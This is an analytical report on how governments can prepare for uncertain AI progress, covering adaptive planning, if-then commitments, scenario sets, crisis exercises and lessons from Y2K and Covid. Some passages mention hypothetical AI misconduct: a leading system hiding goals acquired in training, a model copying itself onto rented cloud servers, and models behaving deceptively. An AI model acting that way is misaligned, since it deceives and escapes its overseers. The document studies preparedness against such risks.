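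A large rise in the lake's level would not be needed before about 2080, but the government could lose the option long before then if it let people build in the wrong places. So the plan includes rules now on where people can build, and new sluices that can handle higher water whenever the old ones need replacing. The equivalent for general AI might be to use an upgrade the government had to do anyway to build a benefits system that could pay every adult within a month.

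Newer model results suggested that existing policy might last about 50 years instead of 30. A ministry committed to starting major works on a fixed date would have started far too early, while one following signposts could wait longer.

Haasnoot and colleagues point out that a government usually cannot wait until one measure fails before starting the next, because the next takes time to put in place. The trigger for starting it has to come before the tipping point, when the old measure fails, by at least that lead time. After a flood in 1953, the Dutch needed about half a century to complete their programme of dikes, dams and barriers, according to Climate Change Post.

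With AI this matters a great deal, because the signposts move so quickly. Suppose a government wants a measure in place by the time AI models have a 50% time horizon of *h*. If the measure takes *L* months and the horizon doubles every *d* months, the government has to start when the horizon is

$$h_{\text{trigger}}=\frac{h}{2^{L/d}}$$

If a measure takes two years and must be ready when AI models reach a horizon of 2,000 hours, about a working year, the government has to start before they get there. At the recent pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, the horizon grows about a hundredfold in two years, so the trigger for starting is about 20 hours. Public models have already reached 27 hours. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, the trigger would be about 185 hours, and the government could still wait. For a measure that takes ten years, the trigger would be 50 seconds even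 at the older pace, and AI models passed that years ago.

Triggers are mainly useful for quick measures, or for the quick last stage of slow ones. A government that waits for a signal before starting a ten-year reform will almost certainly finish it too late.

Some signposts are also hard to interpret. Haasnoot and colleagues expect planners to notice changes in land use, population and sea level, which are gradual. Changes in the highest river flows are much harder to detect because they vary so much from year to year. Job losses from AI may be similarly hard to detect, at least early on, because a recession or a change in interest rates could hide them or cause similar losses.

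### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment is a promise to take a stated precaution if an AI system shows a stated dangerous ability. Karnofsky (2024) also includes a promise to delay the system's release if the precaution is not ready. Holden Karnofsky helped METR, which produced the time-horizon measurements, develop the idea in 2023, and he later joined Anthropic.

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024), a think-tank primer by Karnofsky, gives an example involving chemical and biological weapons. The "if" is an AI model that could advise a malicious person without specialist training well enough to give them a substantial chance, say more than 10%, of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The "then" is that the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting such advice, and must store the model's weights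 (the numbers that make it work) so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both should not release the model or even keep it.

People who disagree about timing can still support a developer's commitment to take serious precautions if it builds a model with certain capabilities. Someone who expects such a model next year thinks the commitment will soon lead to those precautions, while someone who expects it in fifty years, or never, thinks it will require little more than some testing. The commitment also gives the developer's security team a target to work towards before the model exists.

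It is difficult to test whether an AI model has the dangerous ability that would trigger precautions. The ideal experiment would be to give novices a laboratory and the model and see whether they could make a weapon, but nobody can responsibly do that. Researchers could instead have people attempt similar tasks with harmless materials, but this is slow and expensive. Most tests therefore use much easier tasks, such as answering questions about biology. A model that fails an easy test is probably safe in this respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Karnofsky suggests starting the precautions when a model gets near the dangerous ability.

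If-then commitments suit sudden dangers that somebody can prevent. Karnofsky acknowledges that they are a poor fit for harm that builds up through many small incidents. That makes them a poor fit for most of what general AI might do to jobs. They also bind only the people who make them. Karnofsky proposed an escape clause for early voluntary commitments that would let a developer stop complying if a rival without such a commitment was close to building more capable models. The clause is understandable, but it would release developers during a close race, when the commitment would matter most.

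Governments could make similar promises about their own conduct. Mengesha and colleagues argue that states need to know well before anyone crosses a threshold who will act, and with what authority, resources and expertise. A government could commit to a procedure without settling the decision in advance. For example, it might promise that if its testers find a model able to hack into power stations without help, a named minister will receive their report within a day and decide within a week whether to restrict the model.

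### Which measures should wait for a signal

Not everything needs a trigger. Sarma and colleagues sort policies into three groups according to what should prompt them.

Planners should base security and safety measures on the abilities AI systems have demonstrated. They also have to consider the circumstances in which those abilities are used, because a model that finds software flaws helps defenders as well as attackers. The RAND researchers recommend assuming the shorter of the plausible timelines when planning security and safety measures.

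Support for research, computing infrastructure and skilled people should continue regardless of the forecasts. Research programmes take years to produce results, and a government that repeatedly stops and restarts them wastes much of the money. This part of the advice is also meant to keep the United States competitive, so a country with other aims might fund different things.

Officials can base economic adjustment measures on the effects they observe, provided the systems for carrying out those measures already exist. Sarma and colleagues add a political reason to build these systems early, because voters may stop supporting investment in AI if they see no credible plan for people who lose their jobs to it.

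The sorting is useful because it gives different ministries different things to watch. A labour ministry need not launch a retraining programme every time a model does well on a mathematics test. But the categories overlap, as the RAND researchers say, and the third works only if disruption is gradual. A labour ministry should therefore monitor AI's abilities too, even if it waits for economic evidence before spending much money.

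### Whether triggers work

Sarma and colleagues want governments to set clear triggers for reassessing their plans. They suggest that planners revise any assumption that general AI is far away if AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research.

Both triggers are open to interpretation. If a multi-week project means at least 80 hours of work, and the time horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, public models will reach that length around the spring of 2027. But they would succeed only half the time, and an official who thinks a system should succeed nine times out of ten could reasonably say that the trigger has not been met. For the second trigger, it is unclear whether the 26% of Anthropic's research and development that its model "led" in August counts as "substantially automated".

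AI has passed many impressive milestones without much response from governments. Sarma and colleagues mention professional exams, tests designed to stay difficult for years, and extremely rapid public adoption. They therefore warn against "trip wires" that would set off a response automatically. They think a threshold is hard to specify in advance, people will dispute its importance when it is crossed, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

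*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, draws the opposite lesson from a similar history. It imagines a promise that a cautious person might have written in 2020, to pause if AI did certain things, such as behaving deceptively or pretending to share its developers' aims. The post argues that AI models have now done or nearly done everything on the list, so companies should pause as if they had made the promise. The argument's weakness is that the list was chosen afterwards, by someone who knew what had happened. But it does show how easily people get used to things that would once have alarmed them, and writing a threshold down in advance at least makes it embarrassing to move.

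The most detailed experience with if-then commitments so far comes from Anthropic, which adopted them in 2023. In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) reports that the levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it had expected. Its models now pass most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing is not strong evidence that the risk is high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such studies also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

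Anthropic introduced the stricter safeguards anyway, in May 2025, as a precaution. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but this mostly did not happen. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that would come early enough to prevent serious danger and late enough to convince the world. The grey zone between those two points may last for years. The problem with the evidence seems real, although Karnofsky has a reason to find fault with the old policy, having led the work on the new one, which replaces some firm commitments with public goals.

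Mengesha and colleagues see the same danger for governments, and compare it to climate negotiations. People can disagree about where a threshold should be or whether anyone has crossed it, and either dispute can delay a joint response.

These are good reasons not to let a test score shut down an industry automatically, but weaker reasons not to automate cheap, reversible steps such as sending in inspectors, briefing ministers or doubling the number of testers. For expensive steps, it makes more sense for a trigger to start a review with a deadline and a named person in charge. The government should also decide beforehand what it will do if the evidence is ambiguous, since it probably will be. Otherwise, officials can keep asking for another study. Lempert and colleagues warn that decision-makers sometimes pretend to be adaptive to put off hard choices or leave them to someone else.

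Firm promises also have drawbacks. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from the research organisation GovAI, concludes that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow in practice. It also raises the concern that other companies will use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If a government announces a dramatic response to some threshold and then does nothing when it is reached, people will be less likely to believe its next announcement.

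### Evidence that the methods improve decisions

There is little evidence on whether these methods work better than others. Haasnoot and colleagues quote earlier planning researchers, who argued that following one plan over time proves little without a competing plan to compare it with. A country has only one future, so nobody can see how the Netherlands, for example, would have done with a different method.

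They tested their own method on paper because they had no computer model fast enough to explore the pathways properly. They relied on expert judgement and earlier studies, and made many simplifying assumptions. They cite other research that found adaptive policies effective and worth their cost, but conclude only that their own method deserves further testing. Lempert and colleagues are similarly modest. Their study of growth and the environment began with a single policy, a pollution tax, and they did not intend anyone to act on its results.

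Planners have found these methods worth using. The Dutch Delta Programme, which prepares the country for floods and droughts, included the lake example in its guide to adaptive planning, and planners have used related methods for the Thames Estuary, New York City and the Port of Los Angeles. This shows that officials can understand the methods and fit them into ordinary government work, but not that they made better decisions as a result. AI is also harder to plan for than water, because developers can speed up their work when a competitor gets ahead.

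In the one small pilot for AI, Mengesha and colleagues compared several rules for choosing what governments should be able to do in a crisis. Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking of measures. If this held up, governments could start on the top-ranked measures before deciding how much risk they are willing to take. But the team had rated only 13 of 65 possible measures, each at most twice, and puts little weight on the result.

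The best evidence that any of these methods has changed an organisation's behaviour again comes from Anthropic. The company says its commitments pushed it to develop better filters for blocking requests about chemical and biological weapons. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse for this purpose without something like the policy, because the work needed help from many busy teams with other priorities. This is an insider's judgement, and there is no similar company without a policy to compare Anthropic with.

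Karnofsky is less sure that the effort went to the right things. The policy led Anthropic to focus on preventing theft of model weights, possibly at the expense of many small, dull improvements to its general security. When the company turned to the next level of safeguards, the goals were so daunting that people lost their earlier urgency. A target that a team could reach in a year or two seems to have worked much better than one that nobody knew how to meet.

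## Scenarios, crisis exercises and reviews of emergency capacity

Planners need scenarios to test where a plan would fail. The British government has written two sets. The newer one, the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), came out in June and describes five ways AI could develop by the end of the decade. The office wrote it with the AI Security Institute and the science ministry, and wants all departments to start their planning from the same scenarios.

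### Five British scenarios for 2030

The scenarios combine six uncertainties, which the office chose because they matter a great deal and are hard to predict. They are how capable AI becomes, how widely companies and countries share in the best systems, how secure AI is against malfunction and misuse, how much people use it, how many jobs it replaces, and how far governments cooperate. Each scenario has a score from 1 (low) to 5 (high) on each of them:

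| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The scores cover only the range that the office finds plausible for 2030, so even a capability of 1 means AI substantially better than that of mid-2026. (An annex gives Slow Burn a 2 for access instead of a 3.)

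In the Slow Burn scenario, progress slows after 2028 as computing power and good training data run short, and organisations give AI little freedom to act. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones, which helps both small businesses and criminals.

Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also share a level of capability, with AI able to do most of a remote worker's tasks. In Augmented Growth, people still supervise most of the work, and unemployment stays stable. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles from 2029, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes abroad. In Take-Off, the most extreme scenario, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the leading system hides goals that it picked up by accident in training.

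The two pairs are the most useful part of the set. A labour ministry that knew exactly how capable AI would be in 2030 would still not know whether to expect a boom or mass unemployment, because that also depends on how firms use the technology and who owns it.

The office gives no probabilities for the scenarios. It also leaves out any response by the British government, so that officials can add a policy and work out what it would change. This makes the scenarios somewhat gloomier than the real future is likely to be, since a government would presumably respond to recession-level unemployment.

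### How 32 combinations became five

The Government Office for Science prepared its first set of scenarios, *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2024), in a hurry for the AI Safety Summit of November 2023. With help from more than 70 experts, it listed 27 uncertainties and sorted them into five groups. It then described two extreme outcomes for each group, which gives 32 possible combinations.

To shorten the list, the office checked each extreme against every extreme of the other uncertainties for pairs that made no sense together. A single impossible pair rules out eight of the 32 combinations, because the other three uncertainties can combine in 2³ = 8 ways. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they thought would make the most diverse and informative set.

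The experts were choosing for variety, so nobody can infer probabilities from the set of scenarios. For example, progress slows in two of the current five, but that does not mean it has a 40% chance of slowing.

For the 2026 set, the office separated job displacement from adoption, since AI can spread widely without replacing many workers. Six uncertainties would allow 64 combinations, but the office describes the narrowing only for the original five, and most of the new scenarios are rewritten versions of old ones:

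| 2023 set | 2026 set | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Developers find new uses for AI even without great technical progress |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and the benefits of open models get more attention |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption rises from 3 to 5, because mass job losses require many firms to use AI |
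| AI on a Knife Edge | Take-Off | Security falls from 4 to 1, and cooperation from 2 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place |

In 2023 the office avoided any largely favourable scenario because most of its experts thought a good outcome would require government action. It later added the Augmented Growth scenario to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities.

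The five scenarios still leave out a world in which very capable AI spreads slowly. Every scenario with a capability score of 3 or more has an adoption score of 4 or 5. Yet the office accepts that costs, laws or habits might slow the spread of very capable AI, which is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor expect. A department that used only these five scenarios would not test its plans against that possibility.

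Users can narrow the range of scenarios further. The health department adapted the scenarios for hospitals and social care and used interviews to check whether they were believable. It assumed advanced AI would arrive and kept only the three scenarios with the highest capability. This is a sensible way to look for pressure on the health service, but it doesn't show what happens if the service plans for AI that doesn't arrive, for example by training too few radiologists.

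### The OECD's four trajectories

The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, published a narrower set of scenarios in February 2026. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe how AI progress might stall, slow, continue or accelerate. They score nine kinds of ability, from language to handling physical objects, and mostly leave others to work out the effects on jobs or international relations.

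The OECD also assigns no probabilities to its scenarios, but it asked nine technical experts what they expected. Their answers mostly matched the scenarios in which progress slows or continues, though all nine thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible and none was very confident. The British office reports no such answers, so the OECD scenarios give planners a slightly better idea of where opinion was concentrated.

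A small change in the assumed rate of progress makes a large difference by 2030. The usual estimate at the time was that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months. At that rate, it would double eight times between October 2025, when Hobbs and colleagues stopped collecting evidence, and mid-2030, growing by a factor of about 250. In the accelerating scenario, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes seven months, there would be about 16 doublings over the same period, and task length would grow by a factor of about 65,000.

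Part of the slowest scenario is already out of date. Hobbs and colleagues wrote that if progress stalls, AI in 2030 will do tasks that take a person hours. By METR's measure, the time horizon of public models is already more than three working days. Progress could still stop, as Hobbs and colleagues point out, but in software it would now stop at a higher level than they described. The British set, published four months later, has no scenario in which progress stalls.

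The British and OECD scenarios are otherwise much alike, but this is weak evidence that either set is right. The OECD interviewed a member of the AI Security Institute, which helped to write the British scenarios, and both sets use almost the same words to describe what robots could do after rapid progress.

### A scenario written to recommend a plan

*AI 2040*, a scenario by six forecasters that the AI Futures Project released in July 2026, argues for a course of action it calls Plan A. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which delays it from 2030 to 2040. Developers publish their AI research, which allows dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. To discourage cheating, the countries keep the means to destroy one another's AI computing power.

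The forecasters do not expect governments to adopt Plan A. According to a summary by the company Timewell, they put the chance of that at 3% to 15%, and the chance of an all-out race at 25% to 50%. Their scenario is a prediction only of what they think would follow if governments adopted the plan.

They wrote it as a story because they think most AI policy proposals could not be turned into a plausible one. Someone who has to describe a treaty's success month by month must decide who inspects the data centres and what happens when an inspector finds something suspicious. They call this test "scenario scrutiny". It is useful, but few other advocates have applied it to their own proposals.

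The test's obvious weakness is that the same people wrote both the plan and the events that test it. British officials, by contrast, have to stress-test a policy against a future that somebody else wrote. Detail can also make a plan seem more likely to succeed than it is. A plan that needs ten independent steps to go right, each with an 80% chance, will succeed about 11% of the time, however convincing each step looks.

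This may matter most in politics. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that the scenario never considers the American government taking over the AI companies, although politicians would have strong reasons to do so. The British office does consider this. In Take-Off, the leading American developers have merged into a partnership with the government, and in the outlook for Transformation Economy, the United States might nationalise them.

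*AI 2040* centres on a bargain that countries such as Canada and Britain can lobby for but cannot make themselves. It is less useful for deciding what they should do at home if the bargain fails.

### What happens when people play the crisis

Participants in a tabletop exercise have to make the decisions that readers of a scenario can skip over, and they usually have too little time and information to make them.

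In RAND's Day After AGI exercise series, players face an acute crisis for American national or economic security that is also a sign that AI is about to transform the world (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*). A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor, and the players must work out what the event means for the United States and how to respond.

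In another exercise in the series, players concluded that a successful response depended on what the government had done before the crisis. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists their three priorities: rapid analysis of AI systems and cyberattacks, infrastructure that could withstand more damage, and a detailed response plan. A president cannot put any of these in place once an attack has begun. Analysts need training and access to the systems, and owners of power stations and water supplies need years to strengthen them.

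Other exercises focus on the race between developers. In Intelligence Rising, players represent the United States, China and companies such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. This lets them see how a choice that looks reasonable to one company can push everyone else to hurry.

Exercises cannot show how likely any of this is. Suppose that players escalate a conflict in eight games out of ten. The overall chance of escalation is

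$$P(\text{escalation})=\sum_{s}P(\text{escalation}\mid s)\times P(s)$$

where *s* stands for each situation that could arise. The games give a rough estimate of the first factor for a single situation, the one that the designers chose. They give no information about *P*(*s*), the chance that the situation will arise at all. Even the first factor is very uncertain, because eight out of ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 44% and 97%.

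In practice the estimate is worse than that. Players know that a crisis is coming, because the exercise is built around one, and they will not lose an election or a war if they choose badly. The briefing also affects what they do. In the 2024 exercises, even the definition of AGI changed the advice that players gave.

A single crisis exercise can reveal a gap in emergency capacity. If experienced officials cannot say who may order a cloud company to shut down a customer's AI system, either nobody has that power or the people who would need it don't know about it. A lawyer can find out which within a few days, and both problems are worth fixing.

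### What a national risk register leaves out

Britain bases its public risk register on the National Security Risk Assessment, a list of possible disasters. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the assessment excludes emerging risks more than two years away and anything with less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a year. Their sources for these exclusions are from 2018 and 2021, so some details may have changed.

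The two-year limit matters much more than the minimum likelihood. Even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe over the next 25 years is about 1 in 2,500 a year, which is 40 times the minimum. But the assessment includes a risk only once it is two years away. If the government needs a new law and a new agency, and these take five years, it will be three years late. The assessment can therefore prompt, in time, only preparations that take two years or less.

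The short horizon is defensible because officials use the list to prepare for floods and power cuts that could happen this winter, and adding every disputed danger of the 2040s would make it less useful for that. The distant risks therefore need a separate process.

Britain's National Capabilities Assessment is a partial example. It examines whether the government could respond to emergencies, rather than ranking them. In 2026 it covered all 23 of the country's response capabilities, and for the first time a "red team" looked for weaknesses in the assessment.

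AI fits poorly into this system. The risk register classifies it as a chronic risk, a slow pressure that makes other problems worse, rather than a possible cause of a sudden emergency. In August 2026, before the British government announced new measures in October, Mengesha and colleagues concluded that the capabilities assessment was the only working way for Britain to prepare for an AI emergency. Nobody had clear responsibility for working out what such an emergency would require of different departments.

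### Reviews of what governments could do in an emergency

A government can learn a lot from a scenario without estimating how likely it is. Mengesha and colleagues show this with the example of an unreleased AI model that copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can find out today who would notice, which agency would take charge, whom it would have to consult, and whether the law would let it enter the cloud company's systems or order a shutdown.

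Several groups have begun to study how governments could prepare for AI emergencies. In 2024, Akash Wasil and three co-authors examined how well the US federal government could detect and respond to national security threats from AI. In September 2025, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published a report on preparing for AI security incidents. A month later, Benjamin Boudreaux and other RAND researchers, some of whom had also worked on the Robot Insurgency exercise, argued that governments should plan for a loss of control over AI and outlined how to start.

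These reviews are closer to practical preparation than scenarios are, because they start from the duties and powers of real agencies. But they are still outsiders' judgements about systems nobody has yet had to use in such an emergency. Mengesha and colleagues also object that such work covers either one type of threat or a few hand-picked scenarios, so nobody can tell which response capabilities would be useful most often.

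The European Union and California now require AI developers to report some serious incidents. These reports do little good unless the officials who receive them can establish what happened and contain the damage, so the new laws make it more urgent to review emergency capacity.

### Planning around response capabilities

Defence and emergency planners have long used capability-based planning to choose what to build when they cannot predict the threat. They take a wide range of scenarios, work out what each would require of the government, and give priority to whatever is useful in many of them. Mengesha and colleagues, a five-person team in a research programme run by Arcadia Impact, adapted this method to AI.

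The choice of scenarios can distort the planning that follows. American emergency planners once drew up a list of national response capabilities from 15 scenarios, 12 of which were about terrorism, so the list favoured defences against terrorists. It also became outdated, because the scenarios stayed the same long after the threats had changed.

To avoid this, the team systematically varied four types of crisis: loss of control over AI, a group using AI to seize power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type, the team picked three yes-or-no features. In a cyberattack, for example, these are whether somebody intended the harm, whether few or many people have the dangerous AI, and whether the AI acts without human approval. The three features give eight combinations for each type, and the team looked for a published scenario to fit each combination. If several fitted, it took the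 most severe.

Eight combinations for each of four types would make 32 scenarios, but the team gives the library's total as 28 in one place and 29 in another.

The team then listed 65 response capabilities, each made up of an action and something to act on, such as "contain" and "computing power". Raters consider each one in each scenario and write down their reasons before giving a score. They answer three yes-or-no questions:

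- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time, without special preparation?
- Would the response fail without it?

They also rate how effective it would be and how much harm it would do to others, both on a three-point scale.

The answers depend on when the government acts, so the raters go through each scenario step by step. In the scenario where the model copied itself to rented computers, suppose the government could cut off its computing power. On the first day nobody knows about the copies, so the government has no reason to act. On the third day a cloud company reports something strange, and the government can still reach all the copies, so the raters judge the effect of a cut-off then. Next, they find the last moment before delay would make the cut-off less effective or more harmful, and ask whether an unprepared government could have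 managed it by then.

A government can use the same ratings to follow different priorities. The pilot compared five rules:

| Rule | A response capability counts in a scenario if |
|---|---|
| No regret | it helps and does no severe harm to others |
| Decisive only | it changes the course of the crisis and does no severe harm |
| Do no harm | it helps and costs only money and effort |
| Load-bearing | it helps and nothing can replace it |
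| Worst case | it helps, nothing can replace it, and the scenario threatens human survival |

The score under each rule is the share of scenarios in which the response capability counts, with all scenarios weighted equally. This avoids forecasts, but the scores still depend on the choice of scenarios. Adding five more cyberattacks to the library, for example, would raise the score of every capability that works against cyberattacks.

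### What the pilot found, and how little it proves

The team had time to rate only 13 of the 65 response capabilities, each at most twice. It judged that a government would need to prepare 12 of the 13 in advance, because the government could not count on improvising them across the scenarios as a whole.

Some types of crisis looked harder to handle than others. The gap between what the scenarios required and what a government could improvise was 62% for loss of control and 57% for seizures of power, but 38% for biological threats and 36% for cyberattacks. This is plausible, since governments already have public health laboratories and cybersecurity agencies, but no country has an agency with experience of recapturing an AI system.

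In the most demanding loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were essential at the same time. If that is right, partial preparation might achieve very little. If each of the 12 had a 90% chance of working when the government needed it, and their failures were unrelated, all 12 would work only about 28% of the time.

Getting institutions to act together and coordinating with other countries ranked near the top under most of the rules. Under the "decisive only" rule, however, the share of scenarios in which mobilising institutions counted fell to 4%, or about one scenario, while the share for containing an AI system already in use rose to 32%, or about nine. Coordination is nearly always useful but rarely ends a crisis by itself, so a government that followed only the popular "no regret" rule might neglect the few measures that could end one.

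The agreement between the other rules is weaker evidence for the ratings than it looks, because the rules overlap enough to produce somewhat similar rankings even if the ratings were poor. Whatever counts under "do no harm" or "decisive only" also counts under "no regret", and whatever counts under "worst case" also counts under "load-bearing".

The ratings are informed guesses. The team assigned them itself instead of asking a large panel of experts, and no government has dealt with most of these situations. Its preference for severe scenarios probably led it to rate more response capabilities as indispensable and fewer as easy to improvise. The team also assumed a generally competent government, so the ratings cannot show whether Britain or any other country is ready. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits.

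They also compared their library with the five British scenarios for 2030. Every crisis in the library could occur in at least two of the scenarios, so they conclude that the government cannot dismiss these crises as outside the range it already considers possible. But this was a first attempt, and it counted a crisis as possible in a scenario even if only a weakened version could occur there. Most of the crises fit Take-Off much better than Slow Burn, where only 14% of them could occur. How many of the crises a government needs to prepare for therefore still depends partly on how fast it expects AI to progress.

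A full version of the study would pair each of 28 scenarios with each of 65 response capabilities. That makes 1,820 pairs, with up to five judgements for each, or about 9,000 for a single rater. The team tried using language models as raters, but somebody would have to check their ratings against those of human experts before relying on them. Even with a complete set of ratings, a government would know only what to have ready, and would still have to decide when to pay for it.

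Two of the team's recommendations need no further study. Governments could name a lead institution for each type of crisis, and check which contacts at AI developers, cloud companies and foreign regulators they could rely on in an emergency. Both steps require few resources and are useful however soon general AI arrives. A single exercise in which two agencies each wait for the other to act would be reason enough to name lead institutions, and officials could start checking contacts with a few telephone calls.

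## What earlier preparations achieved

Crisis exercises and expert ratings depend on guesses about how an emergency would go. For past threats, historians can check what people did and what happened next. The best-known cases cannot be used to estimate how often preparation works, because there are few of them and people remember them partly for their bad or strange endings. They are more useful for understanding why preparation works or fails.

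### The year 2000 problem

Early programmers saved computer memory by storing years as two digits. On 1 January 2000, a program written this way might read "00" as 1900 and miscalculate a pension or stop working. Engineers knew the cause, the remedy and the exact date years ahead, but they didn't know how many programs had the fault. Companies and governments searched their code, corrected or replaced the faulty programs, and tested the results by setting computer clocks forward.

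The research firm Gartner estimated that fixing the Year 2000 computer problem cost $300 billion to $600 billion worldwide, and the US Commerce Department estimated about $100 billion for the United States. Very little went wrong when the date changed. A ground station that processed American spy satellite images failed for a few days, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women.

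Italy, Russia and South Korea spent much less, started later, and also had few serious failures. The economist John Quiggin and other critics concluded that much of the money was wasted and that many organisations could have waited to see what broke. Defenders of the spending reply that these countries depended less on computers, which is more convincing for Russia than for South Korea. They also point out that late starters could use software others had already repaired.

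This second reply makes the comparison between countries hard to interpret. Suppose ten countries use the same banking program and one pays the supplier to fix it. All ten are then safe, so a researcher who compares their spending will find no benefit, even though all ten would have had failures if nobody had paid. The low-spending countries are good evidence that the last few billions bought little, but poor evidence about the first few, because every country entered 2000 with at least some repaired software.

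### Britain's plan for the wrong pandemic

Pandemic planners did not know when the next pandemic would come, but they had precedents, including the influenza pandemics of 1918, 1957 and 1968. British planners concentrated on influenza. The health department bought Tamiflu, an influenza drug that does not work against Covid-19, and spent £424 million on it between 2006 and 2013, according to the National Audit Office.

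Hallett (2024) concludes in *Module 1 report*, the first report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, that Britain was not among the countries best prepared for a pandemic in 2019, although many people there and abroad thought it was. Its only pandemic strategy dated from 2011, and the government virtually abandoned it as soon as it faced Covid-19. The strategy included too little on preventing a pandemic or on the economic and social damage that the response might do. Britain also had no system that it could quickly expand to test people, trace their contacts and isolate the infected.

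Some of the causes were organisational. Hallett calls the institutions responsible for emergency planning "labyrinthine" and finds that officials learned too little from their own exercises. Ministers, who often had no training in emergencies, heard too narrow a range of scientific opinion and did not challenge it enough. Advisers had too little freedom to disagree, and groupthink often weakened their advice.

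Several of these faults could have been seen without knowing which virus would arrive, although an inquiry like this has hindsight, which makes almost any plan look narrow. Anyone could have noticed that a strategy was nine years old, or asked how many tests a day the country could run. Contact tracing would also have helped against many diseases, while the Tamiflu was meant for only one.

Hallett writes that better preparation might have avoided some of the pandemic's human suffering and financial loss, and is confident that it would have saved far more than it cost. The first claim is plausible. The second is probably right, given how expensive the pandemic was, but an inquiry into one country cannot measure how much a better plan would have saved.

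### Whether preparedness scores predicted deaths

Comparing countries might be a better test of preparation. The Global Health Security Index, published in October 2019, scored countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. COVID-19 emerged within months, and at first the scores seemed to be a very poor guide to how well countries coped.

A 2020 analysis, *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, compared these two preparedness scores with reported Covid-19 deaths per million up to July 2020. The correlations were weak (0.31 and 0.37) and in the wrong direction, as countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths. Two years later, *Analyzing the GHSI puzzle of whether highly developed countries fared worse* noted that the scores had failed most of the published tests.

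One reason is that well-prepared countries count infections and deaths more completely. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* cites estimates that health systems worldwide detected only about 7% of infections, and that true deaths were at least three times the reported number. Suppose two countries each lose 1,000 people per million, but the better-prepared one records 90% of its deaths and the other records 30%. The first reports 900 deaths per million and the second 300, so the better-prepared country appears to have done three times as badly. Rich countries also have older populations, for whom Covid-19 was far more dangerous.

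The results also depended on the date of the comparison. *The Global Health Security Index* (Goldschmidt, 2022) compared index scores with death rates in Britain and the larger European Union countries. Early in the pandemic, higher scores went with higher death rates, with a correlation of 0.52. By the end of 2020 there was no correlation, and by July 2021 higher scores went with lower death rates, with a correlation of −0.55. *State-level public health preparedness indices as predictors of COVID-19 mortality outcomes* (Boyce, 2023) found that results for US states also changed during 2020, and that most of the associations were not statistically significant.

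*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) adjusted for both under-reporting and age. It used excess deaths, those above the number expected in normal years, which are harder to miss than deaths that a doctor has to attribute to Covid-19. After these adjustments, better-prepared countries had lower death rates across the 183 studied. Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which helped create the index, but the adjustments are reasonable and any critic might have asked for them. According to PHCC, a public health research group in New Zealand, the index scores predicted lower excess mortality in mainland countries but not in island countries, which could close their borders whatever their score.

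Adjusting for age did not settle the question, however. In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) made their own adjustments to data from 177 countries and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infection rates or the share of infected people who died. Trust in government and in other people was more closely linked to low infection rates.

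Another problem is that preparedness is correlated with wealth. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, studied 59 countries. Across all of them, countries with higher scores had lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021. But advanced economies averaged 58 points on the index and emerging ones 47, and within each group the link mostly disappeared. The index may largely have measured which countries were rich and well run.

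That conclusion calls for some caution because splitting 59 countries into two groups makes a real link harder to detect, and because Jang and colleagues used the 2021 edition of the index, whose scores could reflect what countries did after the pandemic began. Early detection and a low-risk environment, which covers factors such as political stability, were still associated with lower mortality in 2021.

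The studies give good reason to distrust a single readiness score, though they do not show that preparation is useless. An index of national readiness for general AI would probably rank rich countries near the top, but officials there should not take much comfort from it. They would learn more from a direct test, such as how quickly the government can inspect a suspect data centre.

### Institutions that existed before the crisis

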